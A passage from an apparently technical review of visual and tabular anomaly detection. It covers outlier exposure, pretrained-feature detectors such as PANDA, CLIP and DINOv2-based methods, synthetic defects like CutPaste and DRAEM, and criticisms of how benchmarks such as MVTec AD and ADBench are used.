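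Research on classifiers with labelled normal classes fits this account. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) compares several sources of outliers, using a separate collection of small object photographs as the test anomalies. Outliers generated to lie close to the normal data helped most, followed by CIFAR-100 photographs and then house numbers. All three were better than no outliers. House numbers differ clearly from the normal data, but mostly in ways that don't matter for telling one object from another.

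Users can't easily check in advance whether random web images will work as outliers, because that requires knowing roughly what the anomalies will look like. Web images are a reasonable choice when the expected anomaly is the wrong kind of object in front of the camera. For subtle damage, the outliers must look more like damaged products, which is the purpose of synthetic defects.

### Criticism of the benchmarks

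If success depends on this match, a high one-vs-rest score partly reflects how the researchers built the test. Ahmed and Courville give an example of how such scores can mislead. Suppose only one kind of animal in the training and test data has fur. A network can score well by recognising that animal from its fur alone, regardless of shape, but it will then fail to detect a different furry animal as an anomaly.

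Some recent tests also let anomalies influence training indirectly. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* doesn't use anomalies to update the network's weights, but every 20 steps it measures performance on validation data that contains the anomalous classes, then reports the test score of the best version. The choice of when to stop training therefore depends on the same classes that appear in the final test. A factory facing a new kind of defect would have no examples of it to use for validation.

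Benchmarks of tabular data, where each example is a row of measurements, have a similar weakness. In *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, Röchner, Kammler and colleagues (2025) showed this with a deliberately trivial detector that scores an example by the fraction of its features that fall below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of the normal data. On ADBench it had the second-best average rank of five detectors, slightly ahead of Deep SVDD, and its results did not differ significantly from those of any of the other four. Yet it fails on a case as simple as normal points that form a ring, because an anomaly in the empty centre has an ordinary value on each axis and scores zero.

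*MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such results. Three of the strongest detectors on ADBench are a diffusion-based method, a network trained entirely on synthetic tables, and a decades-old method that measures the distance to the nearest neighbours. Although they seem very different, all three in effect model anomalies as normal data with extra random noise in every feature. The paper infers from which methods do well that most anomalies in ADBench probably look like this. The evidence is indirect, but it matches the pattern in images, where a method does well when its reference distribution suits the benchmark.

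Their replacement separates 790 datasets with real problems, such as fraud and faults, from 856 one-vs-rest datasets, which treat one class as normal and the rest as anomalies. They call only the first kind "semantic", although image researchers also use that word for an object from a different class, such as a frog among cars. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) describes the real problems as more realistic but still defends one-vs-rest tests as useful, for example for out-of-distribution detection. That seems fair as long as nobody averages results from the two kinds together.

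Röchner and colleagues go further and propose comparing detectors within scenarios, which are groups of applications with the same types of data and anomaly, available labels and consequences of errors. They acknowledge the objection that many small benchmarks would make it easier for researchers to pick one on which their method wins. They answer that the application should determine the scenario before anyone chooses a method. For outlier exposure, this would at least prevent researchers from treating a result on frogs and cars as evidence of performance on damaged screws.

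Ruff and colleagues themselves suggested in 2021 that the field should move to harder benchmarks such as MVTec AD. MVTec AD has since become too easy for specialised methods, and *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025) criticises how some of them achieved their scores. Several papers used the test set to decide when to stop training. Others cropped the edges of each image, which removes possible false alarms but would also miss any defect there.

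Baitieva and colleagues retested eight detectors without these practices on other datasets, including one from real production with more than 20 types of defect. On the production data, PatchCore's AUC was still fairly high at 88.0%, but with no more than 2% of bad parts let through, it could automatically clear only 16.5% of good ones. People would still have to inspect the other 83.5% of good parts.

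## Do pretrained networks make auxiliary outliers unnecessary?

BCE, HSC and CSI start from random weights, so they must learn every feature from the normal images, their altered copies or the outliers. A pretrained network has already trained on a large collection of other images, such as ImageNet, so its features separate many kinds of object and texture before it processes any normal examples. A detector can then simply measure how far a new image lies from the normal ones.

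### Distance to the nearest normal images

*PANDA* (Reiss, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple detector of this kind, called DN2. It passes the normal images through a network pretrained on ImageNet, whose weights stay fixed, and stores the features from just before the final classification layer. The anomaly score of a new image is its average distance from the *k* closest stored images in this feature space.

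DN2 averaged an AUC of 92.5% on CIFAR-10, above transformation prediction (90.1%) but below CSI (94.3%). Its advantage over transformation prediction was much larger where normal images were scarce. With about 30 photographs of each bird species in CUB, DN2 reached 95.3%, against 64.4% for transformation prediction. In later work, BCE with the full set of random outliers reached only 84.1% on these birds.

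Like other methods that flag inputs where normal data are sparse, DN2 in effect assumes that anomalies are spread evenly, in its case across the space of pretrained features. The assumption is far more useful there than for raw pixels, because distances in feature space reflect differences that helped to tell ImageNet's classes apart.

Pretrained features don't improve every method. When Reiss and colleagues used them to initialise a transformation-prediction network, its score on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.1% to 86.6%. The method relies on the network making more errors on anomalies than on normal images, but pretraining raised its accuracy at recognising how anomalies had been rotated from 51.6% to 61.3%. Accuracy on normal images fell slightly, so the gap between normal images and anomalies shrank.

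### How PANDA adapts the features

PANDA fine-tunes the pretrained network on the normal data with the Deep SVDD loss, which pulls normal examples towards a centre *c*. This brings back the risk of collapse. Reiss and colleagues observed that anomalies first move away from the centre during training, relative to the average distance of normal images, and later move back towards it. Stopping after a fixed number of passes, such as 15 on CIFAR-10, therefore works well on most datasets.

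Their main version instead penalises changes to the weights that mattered most in pretraining:

loss = Σ ‖ψ(*x*) − *c*‖² + (λ/2) Σ *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here ψ(*x*) are the features of a normal image, θᵢ is a pretrained weight and θᵢ* its new value. *F*ᵢ measures how sensitive the ImageNet loss is to that weight, so training can freely change weights that hardly affected ImageNet classification but not the important ones. On a test with cats and dogs, this penalty gave 97.3%, compared with 91.9% for early stopping. Both methods reached 96.2% on CIFAR-10. PANDA still scores an image by its nearest neighbours, which worked about two points better on CIFAR-10 than distance from the centre.

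The same paper casts doubt on how much Deep SVDD's own training contributes. When Reiss and colleagues replaced it with whitening, a fixed formula that rescales the autoencoder's features to have equal spread, the CIFAR-10 average fell only from 64.8% to 64.6%.

### Scoring an image against two phrases

CLIP, a network from OpenAI, makes it possible to do without normal images as well. It trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, and learned to give an image and its own caption similar features and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. Liznerski and colleagues used it as a zero-shot detector, meaning one with no training for the task. If airplanes are normal, the detector compares each image with two phrases, "a photo of a airplane" and "a photo of something". With *a* as the image's similarity to the first phrase and *b* as its similarity to the second, the anomaly score is

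*s(x)* = exp(100*b*) / (exp(100*a*) + exp(100*b*))

An airplane picture with *a* = 0.27 and *b* = 0.24 would score 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.05. A frog with *a* = 0.18 and *b* = 0.23 would score about 0.99. The factor of 100 spreads the scores out but doesn't affect the AUC, because the ranking depends only on *b* − *a*.

The user still has to name the normal class, which is easy for airplanes but much harder for "a screw of this model with no damage to its thread".

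### What outliers added in 2022

Outlier exposure combines easily with either approach. For PANDA, Reiss and colleagues added a final classification layer and trained it, together with the pretrained features, to separate normal images from outliers. This is an ordinary classifier with a better initialization. Liznerski and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to lower the score described above for normal images and raise it for outliers.

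| Test | PANDA, normal data only | PANDA with outliers | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP fine-tuned with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 98.9% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet-30 | – | – | 99.88% | 99.90% |
| CUB (birds) | – | – | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| DTD (textures) | – | – | 90.2% | 94.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 95.6% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 94.7% |
| MNIST | – | – | 59.0% | 96.0% |
| Cats and dogs | 97.3% | 94.5% | – | – |
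| Aerial photographs | 94.3% | 95.9% | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, training with auxiliary outliers reduced PANDA's ranking errors from 3.8% of pairs to 1.1%, so pretrained features did not make outliers unnecessary on that test. On ImageNet-30, zero-shot CLIP ranked only 0.12% of pairs wrongly, which left almost no errors for outlier training to correct.

The 37-point gain on MNIST mostly shows that the two phrases work badly for handwritten digits, so it is weaker evidence for outliers than its size suggests. Fine-tuning gave CLIP both normal images and outliers, and either could have produced the improvement. Deep SVDD, trained on normal digits alone, did about as well as fine-tuned CLIP on MNIST, and BCE did better with outliers but no pretraining. The same caution applies to Fashion-MNIST, where PANDA, trained on normal images alone, beat fine-tuned CLIP.

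PANDA's results isolate the effect of outliers better, although the loss and the score also changed. They show that outliers can make detection worse. The clothes in Fashion-MNIST are greyscale, whereas PANDA's outliers were colour photographs from the web. Reiss and colleagues suggest that the network may learn to separate the two by colour, which doesn't help it tell a coat from a shirt. CLIP improved with the greyscale outliers that Liznerski and colleagues used. For cats and dogs, fur probably distinguishes the normal animal from most random photographs, but not from the anomalies, which also have fur.

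### Does pretraining hide a form of outlier exposure?

A network pretrained on ImageNet has trained on labelled images of frogs, ships and trucks. If a test treats airplanes as normal and frogs as anomalies, the detector's training set contains no frogs, but the network learned its features partly from images of them. Liznerski and colleagues raise this objection themselves and call the experimental soundness of pretrained models "at least questionable". A detector might do well on such tests and then fail on kinds of object absent from its pretraining.

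Liznerski and colleagues base their reply on a check by CLIP's developers, who removed data that overlapped with the test datasets and found an insignificant average drop in performance. This answers the worry that CLIP had memorised the test pictures, but not the broader worry that it had already learned the test classes. Even if none of CLIP's 400 million captioned web images came from CIFAR-10, they would still include a great many frogs with "frog" in the caption. Liznerski and colleagues also leave DN2 and PANDA out of the ImageNet-30 comparison because those detectors use ImageNet features, yet nearly every CIFAR-10 class has a close counterpart in ImageNet as well.

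However, pretrained features also help detect anomalies beyond familiar objects. DN2 reached 93.0% on aerial photographs, compared with 73.3% for transformation prediction. On microscope images of white blood cells, it reached 87.4%, compared with 75.4% for the best of three methods without pretraining. ImageNet has no classes for defective blood cells or damaged screws, so features learned from ordinary objects must also transfer to some unfamiliar differences.

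Pretraining also differs from outlier exposure in that it doesn't fix the normal class in advance. A network trained to distinguish airplanes from random photographs is a detector for airplanes, with those photographs as its reference distribution. Pretrained features don't favour any class as normal, so the same network can be used with airplanes as normal and frogs as anomalous, or the reverse. Both methods, however, use outside images to determine which differences matter. A one-vs-rest score obtained with a pretrained network therefore measures how well a detector separates kinds of object that are mostly familiar to the network. It provides little evidence of how well the detector would find types of anomaly absent from every stage of training.

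### Product inspection in 2025 and 2026

Most recent detectors for industrial images build on DINOv2 or DINOv3, large networks from Meta trained on unlabeled photographs. These networks produce separate features for each small patch of an image, which suits defect detection much better than one set of features for the whole image.

Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev (2026), in *SubspaceAD*, need only one normal image per product. They rotate it to make 30 further copies and pass all of them through DINOv2. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which the patch features vary most. Let μ be the mean feature vector and *C* a matrix whose columns are the directions that together account for 99% of the variation. The score of a patch with features *x* is

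*s(x)* = ‖(*x* − μ) − *CC*ᵀ(*x* − μ)‖²

A patch's score measures the part of its deviation from the mean that normal variation does not account for. If the normal features lay along a straight line, the score would be the squared distance from that line. The image's score is the average of its highest-scoring 1% of patches. Keeping 100% of the variation leaves nothing to measure, and the AUC on MVTec AD falls below chance. A patch can also lie far outside the normal range and still score zero if it deviates only in directions in which normal patches vary.

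The method reached an AUC of 97.1% on MVTec AD with one normal image. PRISM reached 92.9% with random features and all the normal images. The features appear to matter more than the formula, because AnomalyDINO, which compares DINOv2 features with their nearest neighbours, scored 96.6% with one image, while PatchCore scored 83.4%. Lendering and colleagues did use one piece of knowledge about the defects, leaving transistors unrotated because a transistor's orientation matters. *One Subspace Is Not Enough* (2026) continues this line of work with local subspaces, again without training.

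The detector with the highest score on MVTec AD does train, but only on normal images. In *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025) pass DINOv2 features through a narrow network and train a decoder to reconstruct them. The decoder should reconstruct defective regions badly because its training included none. But it could become good enough to reconstruct defects too, so the researchers weaken it in several ways, such as randomly switching off 20% or 40% of the signals in the narrow network.

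| Detector | Normal images per category | MVTec AD | VisA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubspaceAD | 1 | 97.1% | 93.2% |
| SubspaceAD | 4 | 98.0% | 94.7% |
| Dinomaly2 | 8 | 98.7% | 97.4% |
| Dinomaly2 | All | 99.9% | 99.3% |

A single Dinomaly2 network covers all fifteen categories of MVTec AD. Its predecessor, *Dinomaly* (2024), had already reached 99.6% on that benchmark. Other kinds of image remain harder. Dinomaly2 scored 86.7% on medical scans and 84.8% on drone footage.

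Guo and colleagues describe the switched-off signals as "pseudo feature anomaly", a substitute for carefully designed synthetic defects. The distinction from synthetic anomalies is unclear here, as it was for CSI's rotated copies, but the decoder learns to repair the disturbed features, not to classify them as anomalous.

Detectors that train on explicit synthetic defects are close behind, or ahead in some comparisons. *ADPretrain* gives several methods the same DINOv2 features. With the medium-sized model, GLASS, which trains on synthetic anomalies, scored 98.3% on MVTec AD, against 97.7% for CFLOW, which models only normal features. On VisA, CFLOW scored higher, at 94.3% against 93.3% for GLASS. *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports a similar reversal for another method that uses synthetic anomalies, and attributes it to the synthetic defects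 being more like the real ones in one test set than in the other. These methods differ in more than their training anomalies, so the reversals are suggestive at best.

*ADPretrain* also uses anomaly data at an earlier stage, to pretrain the features. This raised PatchCore from 95.5% to 99.0% on MVTec AD and from 82.8% to 92.9% on VisA. A detector that later uses only normal images can thus still benefit from anomalies in its pretraining.

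### The harder MVTec AD 2

MVTec AD 2 separates the leading methods much more clearly. In *SuperADD*, Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) store DINOv3 features from patches of normal images and score each new patch by the distance from its features to the nearest stored ones. They train no weights. To prepare for changes in lighting, they randomly brighten or darken the normal images by up to 20%. They also use normal images to set the threshold, at 1.3 to 1.5 times the score that 95% of normal patches stay below.

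The table gives F1 scores for marking defective pixels on the part of the test set whose labels MVTec withholds. These scores are not comparable with AUCs.

| Detector | Same lighting as in training | Familiar and new lighting mixed |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| SuperAD | 47.8% | 43.2% |
| ISVL | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD | 57.4% | 54.4% |

PatchCore and SuperADD use the same basic idea, so better features probably account for part of the large gap. The two methods also differ in image resolution, thresholds and how they clean up the marked regions, and F1 is sensitive to all three. SuperADD's lead over its direct predecessor, *SuperAD* (2025), is more impressive than it looks, because SuperAD chose its thresholds using labelled defects from the public test images. However, Lendering and colleagues got slightly worse results with DINOv3 than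 with DINOv2, so newer features are not always better.

None of the leading detectors described here trains on random web images, which had hardly helped detect product defects even without pretraining. But Roming and colleagues built SuperADD for a competition that allowed only normal images for training, so the competition's results can't show how much training on real defects would have helped.

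Pretrained networks still leave plenty of room for improvement. SuperADD scored 88.5% on fabric but 11.6% on cans, and 0.4% on cans when the lighting varied. It often missed thin scratches, a single hair in fruit jelly, and absent parts such as the contents of an empty vial. Roming and colleagues propose adding a second store of features taken from synthetic defects, so that a patch could count as anomalous either for being far from normal patches or for being close to a known kind of damage.

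## Can useful anomalies be made from normal data?

A factory that has no photographs of damaged screws can make artificial anomalies by altering photographs of intact ones. For example, a program can cut a strip out of a photograph and paste it across the screw's thread. The result isn't a real defect, but like many real defects, it differs from an intact screw only in a small detail. Random web photographs, which hardly helped on MVTec AD, differ from product photographs in many irrelevant ways. An altered photograph keeps the lighting, the background and most of the product, so only the alteration distinguishes it from a normal photograph.

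### CutPaste

The best-known method of this kind comes from a team at Google. Li, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *CutPaste*, cut a small rectangle of random size and proportions out of a normal image. They sometimes rotate the rectangle or change its colours slightly, and then paste it back at a random place in the same image. A network *g* learns to tell the altered images from the intact ones. If CP(*x*) is the altered copy of a normal image *x*, and CE is the cross-entropy, training minimises the average of

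CE(*g*(*x*), 0) + CE(*g*(CP(*x*)), 1)

So far this is the plain classifier from outlier exposure, with altered products in place of web photographs. After training, however, Li and colleagues discard the classifier's verdict. They pass the normal training images through the network, record the features *f*(*x*) that it computes before its final layers, and fit a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ to them. The anomaly score of a new image is

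*s(x)* = ½ (*f*(*x*) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − μ)

This is half the squared Mahalanobis distance, the distance that PRISM applies to random features. The synthetic defects influence which features the network learns, but the final score is one-class, because it measures only how far a new image lies from the normal ones.

Scoring images with a Gaussian fitted to the features of normal images, instead of with the classifier's output, protects against some of the errors caused by a bad reference distribution. Suppose one learned feature responds to sharp edges, with values around 0 for intact products and around 5 for products with a pasted patch. A smear of oil that hides the product's own edges might get a value of −6. The classifier would then score the smeared product as more normal than an intact one, whereas the Gaussian would place it far outside the normal range. But if the network gives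 every image without extra edges the same value, both methods would score the smeared product as normal.

Li and colleagues trained a separate network from random weights for each category of MVTec AD, with the same settings throughout and five random seeds. They compared several training tasks, always with the Gaussian score:

| What the network learns to recognise | Average AUC on MVTec AD |
|---|---|
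| How far the image was rotated | 73.1% |
| An erased rectangle (Cutout) | 71.3% |
| A thin strip of random colour | 85.0% |
| A pasted rectangle (CutPaste) | 90.9% |
| A pasted thin strip | 93.5% |
| Intact, pasted rectangle or pasted strip (three-way) | 95.2% |

An erased rectangle is a poor training defect because a simple filter can find a flat grey area. The researchers made the task progressively harder. Filling the rectangle with a random colour gave 76.1%, and shifting the colours already there gave 77.8%. Filling it with another piece of the same image, so that its colours and texture no longer made it easy to find, raised the score to 90.9%. Noisy images had failed as outliers for a similar reason.

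Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet raised the three-way average to 96.6%. The pretrained network had already scored 94.5% before any training on synthetic defects, so CutPaste added only about two points. With features from an earlier layer, CutPaste training lowered the AUC on screws from 92.0% to 86.6%.

The ranking of the tasks reverses on the CIFAR-10 one-vs-rest test, where CutPaste scored 69.4% and rotation prediction scored 91.3%. CutPaste relies on anomalies being local breaks in regularity, such as a crack, an interrupted pattern or a part in the wrong place. A photo of a frog in a set of airplane photos is a semantic anomaly with no such break, because each part of the picture continues naturally into the next.

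### DRAEM and Natural Synthetic Anomalies

CutPaste produces rectangles with straight, abrupt edges, which are rare in real damage. Two later methods change the shape of the synthetic defect or its border.

DRAEM, which Vitjan Zavrtanik and colleagues introduced in 2021, starts from Perlin noise, a random pattern that varies smoothly across the image. It thresholds the noise to get irregular blotches, fills them with a texture from an outside collection, and blends them into the product photograph with varying transparency. Its training anomalies are therefore part synthetic and part auxiliary outlier. One network learns to restore the original photograph, and another compares the altered picture with the restored one and marks the altered pixels. Unlike CutPaste, DRAEM keeps this second network's output as its anomaly score.

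Natural Synthetic Anomalies (NSA) replaces a region of a normal image with a patch and hides the seam with Poisson blending. The blending preserves the contrasts inside the patch but adjusts its overall colour and brightness so that its border matches the surroundings. A network therefore can't rely on an abrupt edge and has to detect content that doesn't belong.

Kang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection by Effectively Leveraging Synthetic Images*, consider all three methods unrealistic because CutPaste leaves visible borders, NSA leaves blending artefacts, and DRAEM adds blotches that match no industrial defect. They instead give a pretrained image editor a photograph of an intact product and a written request for a scratch, dent or stain. Because the editor was trained on everyday photographs, it sometimes distorts the whole product or changes nothing. To catch these failures,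 a second pretrained network counts the points that match between the original and edited pictures, and the researchers discard pictures with too few or too many matches. They first train the detector on a large number of easily generated DRAEM-style defects, then fine-tune it on 300 edited images. They report that this improves detection on MVTec AD, although they tested only nine kinds of object and no textures. The method also needs someone to name the defect in advance, which is difficult for unforeseen failures.

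### How real must a synthetic defect be?

Li and colleagues offer some evidence that realism matters little. When they plotted the three-way network's features in two dimensions, the CutPaste examples barely overlapped with the real defects, yet the real defects were also separate from the intact products. They concluded that CutPaste imitates real damage imperfectly, but that what the network learns from it still applies to real defects.

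The plot alone is weak support for this. Training taught the network to put pasted rectangles and strips into classes of their own, so these patches would probably have formed separate clusters even if they looked fairly realistic. The AUC of 95.2% is better evidence, because MVTec AD contains physical damage and the network trained on none of it.

In another test, Li and colleagues pasted digits, squares, ellipses and hearts onto normal images. They filled the shapes with a random colour or part of an unrelated photograph. The CutPaste network averaged 98.3% on these, compared with 81.5% for a network trained on erased rectangles. Most of the shapes were new to the network, but each was still a foreign patch with a sharp outline, so the test required little generalisation.

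A network can also overfit to the synthetic task. Baugh (2022) names this as one of the main challenges in *nnOOD*, which adapts a widely used medical image segmentation system to anomaly detection. *Self-supervised Representation Learning for Reliable Robotic Monitoring of Fruit Anomalies* (2021) measured the problem by comparing how well networks recognised altered fruit with how well the resulting detectors found real bad fruit. When the alteration randomised the colour channels, the two were positively correlated on every dataset. The other alterations gave negative correlations on a dataset of fresh and stale fruit, so further training on them could make the detector worse, and a developer with no real anomalies to test on would see only the rising accuracy on the synthetic task.

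Baugh also warns about ordinary data augmentation, which trains the network on varied copies of normal images so that it learns to ignore the variation. If a developer randomly brightens images of intact products to prepare the detector for changes in lighting, the detector may miss a bleached part. Tack and colleagues had already seen the same effect with CSI's rotated copies.

### Synthetic defects on reusable containers

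The most direct recent test of realism is *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers* (Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues, 2026), which uses photographs of reusable logistics containers, which people now inspect by eye. Even intact containers show wear and discolouration, so the normal data is more varied than in MVTec AD. The dataset has 1,929 images of intact containers and 1,156 of defective ones, covering four types of container from up to five angles.

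The researchers used synthetic defects in two ways. In one, they trained a linear classifier for each type of container on features from a pretrained network with fixed weights, using intact containers as negative examples and synthetic defects as positive ones. In the other, they trained DRAEM and two related detectors, DSR and SuperSimpleNet, all of which create synthetic defects during training. DSR replaces some of an image's features with others, and SuperSimpleNet adds random noise to the features. All three use Perlin noise to choose where to make the alteration.

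The researchers used DRAEM's standard synthetic defects and also designed a recipe specifically for the containers. This recipe places damage mainly on the container instead of the background. The damage covers 1–3% of the image to match the measured size of real defects. All the scores below are for real defects.

| Detector | Anomalies used in training | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | DRAEM's synthetic defects | 65% |
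| Linear classifier | Synthetic defects designed for the containers | 70% |
| Linear classifier | 5% of the real defects | 81% |
| Linear classifier | 10% of the real defects | 88% |
| DRAEM, DSR and SuperSimpleNet | Their usual synthetic defects | 87–90% |

Ten per cent of the real defects is at most about 115 photographs, spread over four types of container, but these helped the linear classifier far more than any number of synthetic defects. This would have been hard to predict from MVTec AD, where the same classifier reached 99.5% on textures with synthetic defects alone and 99.4% with a tenth of the real ones. On objects, it reached 87% and 89%, respectively.

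To explain the difference, Wahyudi and colleagues measured how synthetic and real defects change an image's features. Subtracting the average features of intact containers from those of defective ones gives an arrow, *d*(real), that points from intact to damaged. The average change between an intact image and its altered copy gives another arrow, *d*(syn). The angle between them is

θ = arccos [ *d*(syn) · *d*(real) / (‖*d*(syn)‖ ‖*d*(real)‖) ]

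An angle of 0° means that synthetic and real damage change the features in the same direction, and 90° means that the changes are unrelated. The average angle was 42° for the MVTec textures, 65° for the MVTec objects and 73° for the containers. Moving one unit in the synthetic direction therefore covers about 0.74 units in the direction of real damage on the textures (cos 42°), but only about 0.29 on the containers (cos 73°). A linear classifier scores images along a single direction, so it performs worse when it learns the wrong one in training.

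These angles partly reflect chance and the variety of the defects. The average directions of two halves of the real container defects differed by 23°. The angle between synthetic and real defects exceeded this kind of split-half baseline by 50° for the containers, but by only 27° for the textures and 28° for the objects. The containers stand out more clearly on this measure than on the raw angles. Still, there are only three groups to compare, and very different defects can cancel one another out in an average direction. Wahyudi and colleagues present the mismatch only as a possible explanation.

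They also conclude that synthetic defects work better as a training signal inside detectors such as DRAEM than as labels for a classifier. Across ten kinds of noise, from Perlin noise to a checkerboard, SuperSimpleNet scored between 87% and 89%. DRAEM's scores varied more, but no other noise gave reliably different results from Perlin noise. The linear classifier scored between 47% and 64%. They infer that the detectors apparently need synthetic defects only to differ from intact products.

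The experiment doesn't fully support that contrast, because the two methods differ in more than the role of the synthetic defects. DRAEM trains whole networks on the containers, while the linear classifier uses features not adapted to them. Synthetic defects also supply labels in both methods. DRAEM learns to classify each pixel as altered or intact, and the linear classifier gets one label per image. A cleaner comparison would keep the linear classifier's features and fit a Gaussian to the intact containers, as CutPaste does. The experiment also lacks a detector that uses no anomalies at all, so it can't show how much of the 87–90% is due to synthetic defects.

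The special recipe gave the three detectors no advantage. With it, DRAEM scored 87% and DSR 81%, but SuperSimpleNet fell to 42%, which the researchers attribute to masks that were too small. Matching the size of real damage can therefore make a detector worse if it can't learn from such small areas. Wahyudi and colleagues leave open whether realistic defects would help, because none of their methods came close to producing any.

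The results also varied by type of container, which the averages don't show. With a tenth of the real defects, the linear classifier beat all three detectors on two types, tied on a third and did worse on the fourth.

### Choosing alterations to fit the test

Rotating normal images makes useful anomalies for detecting frogs among airplanes, and pasting patches onto them works for detecting scratches on screws. A researcher who knows what the test contains can choose the alteration to match, but someone who doesn't know what failures to expect can't. In *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022) accuse the field of overstating its progress by cherry-picking alterations this way. They make the same criticism of outlier exposure, because Hendrycks, Liznerski and their colleagues used different outlier collections for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

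They tested how much the choice matters on 420 detection tasks. In 360 of these, one class was normal and another anomalous. In the other 60, the researchers made the test anomalies themselves by erasing a patch of a normal image, flipping it upside down or inverting its colours. This let them compare training alterations that matched the test anomalies exactly with others that did not. The table gives the AUC of Deep SAD on CIFAR-10 images, with the altered images as its training anomalies:

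| Alteration in training | Test: erased patch | Test: flipped image | Test: inverted colours | Test: another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased patch | 99.9% | 58.0% | 55.6% | 59.2% |
| Flipped image | 72.7% | 87.6% | 73.1% | 69.1% |
| Inverted colours | 67.4% | 65.9% | 97.3% | 69.5% |

For each kind of artificial anomaly, training on the matching alteration worked best. The same was true of the other two detectors tested. Training on a poorly matched alteration could be worse than training on none. When the test anomalies had inverted colours, training on erased or pasted patches made Deep SAD worse than Deep SVDD, which trains without anomalies. The size of the alteration also mattered. When the test anomalies were small erased patches, one detector improved if its training patches were up to 40% as wide as the image, but got worse once they reached 60%.

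The match is easy to see in images of house numbers. With the digit 6 as normal and 9 as the anomaly, an autoencoder that reconstructs 6s also reconstructs 9s well, and its AUC is only 54.9%. Yoo and colleagues then trained it to turn rotated 6s upright. The network rotates a 9 as if it were an upside-down 6, which produces a large reconstruction error. This raised the AUC to 90.3%. Most pairs of digits don't match this closely under rotation.

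A method's average can also improve while it gets worse at detecting some anomalies. With airplanes as the normal class, Deep SAD trained on rotated airplanes had a better average than Deep SVDD and was better at detecting birds, frogs and deer. But it was worse at detecting cars and trucks, which Deep SVDD had detected comparatively well. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the rotated airplanes, which still have sky around them, trained the network to focus on anomalies with sky in the picture.

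Their evidence that the match matters is strong, but the charge of cherry-picking fits some cases better than others. A quality inspector usually knows that damage will be small and local before seeing any particular defect, and can reasonably use that knowledge. The charge is stronger when several alterations are compared by their scores on labelled test defects, because a factory with no example defects can't do that. Li and colleagues cite cracks and twists in MVTec AD pictures as their reason for wanting local irregularities, but they also compared their variants on the benchmark's test images. They used the same settings for all fifteen categories, which limits how closely the method could fit any one of them. Even so, 95.2% is probably an optimistic estimate for a new product.

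This criticism of outlier exposure is weaker on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-30, because a user can choose outliers with the same resolution and style as the normal images without knowing anything about the anomalies. The outlier collections also happened to suit the test anomalies, but that is more a fault of the benchmark than of how the outliers were chosen.

### Tuning the alteration without labels

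If a developer has unlabelled data that contains some anomalies, an algorithm could adjust how it alters normal examples so that the results resemble those anomalies. *End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu, 2025) presents such a method, ST-SSAD. Because the unlabelled data is a mixture of normal examples and real anomalies, normal training data combined with synthetic anomalies should resemble it if the synthetic anomalies resemble the real ones.

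The method alternates between two steps. It first trains the network for a step to separate normal images from altered ones. Then it computes the features *z* of every unlabelled image and adjusts the alteration to reduce

½ Σ ( ‖*z* − μ(normal)‖ + ‖*z* − μ(altered)‖ )

where the two μ's are the average features of the normal and the altered images. For any one image, the sum of the two distances is smallest when *z* lies on the straight line between the averages. The loss is therefore high when many unlabelled images lie off to the side, in a direction that the current alteration doesn't produce. A rescaling step prevents the method from lowering the loss by simply shrinking all distances.

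Using this loss requires calculating how a slight change in the alteration would affect the loss. Cutting out a rectangle doesn't allow that, so the researchers replaced it with a soft-edged dark patch whose size, proportions and angle can change gradually. They used this patch for product defects and rotated the images by an adjustable angle for house numbers.

On house numbers, ST-SSAD beat all the baselines in 16 of 18 tasks. With 6 as normal and 9 as the anomaly, it reached 94.4%, compared with 81.7% for the better of two versions that chose angles at random. Results were weaker on MVTec AD, where ST-SSAD did best on nine of 23 types of defect, each tested separately. Its average AUC was about 72%, against 68% for dark patches whose settings changed at random during training, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. It reached 97.3% on threads caught in a metal grid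 but only 7.6% on bits of metal in carpet, where Deep SVDD scored 73.9%. Yoo and colleagues explain that some kinds of damage don't look like a dark patch of any size.

This answers only part of their own objection. The algorithm set the size and shape of the patch, but the researchers chose patches for products and rotations for digits, and they knew which anomalies each test contained. The method also requires anomalies that have already occurred, though they need not be labelled. It could help a factory with a backlog of unsorted photographs, but it can't prepare a detector for a defect that hasn't yet appeared. *TSA on AutoPilot* (Deforce, Lee and colleagues) extends the approach to time series, where an anomaly may be a spike, a sudden break or a change in trend.

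### Training on many kinds of damage

A developer who can't tell which synthetic defect will match the real ones can use several. CutPaste provides some evidence for this. Thin strips worked much better than rectangles on carpets (94.6% against 67.9%), while rectangles worked better on cables (87.1% against 78.8%). Mixing both into one class of altered images raised the average over all categories to 94.3%, higher than either alone, and the three-way version, which treats them as separate classes, reached 95.2%. But the three-way version didn't always match the better of the two defects, and scored only 80.6% on cables.

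Inspection in three dimensions allows a more systematic test, because a program can bend a scanned surface in many well-defined ways. A scan is a cloud of points, and Balapour and Hach (2026), in *Anomaly Factory 3D*, damage it by moving each point *p* near a chosen centre to

*p*′ = *p* + *s* · *B* · *w* · *d*

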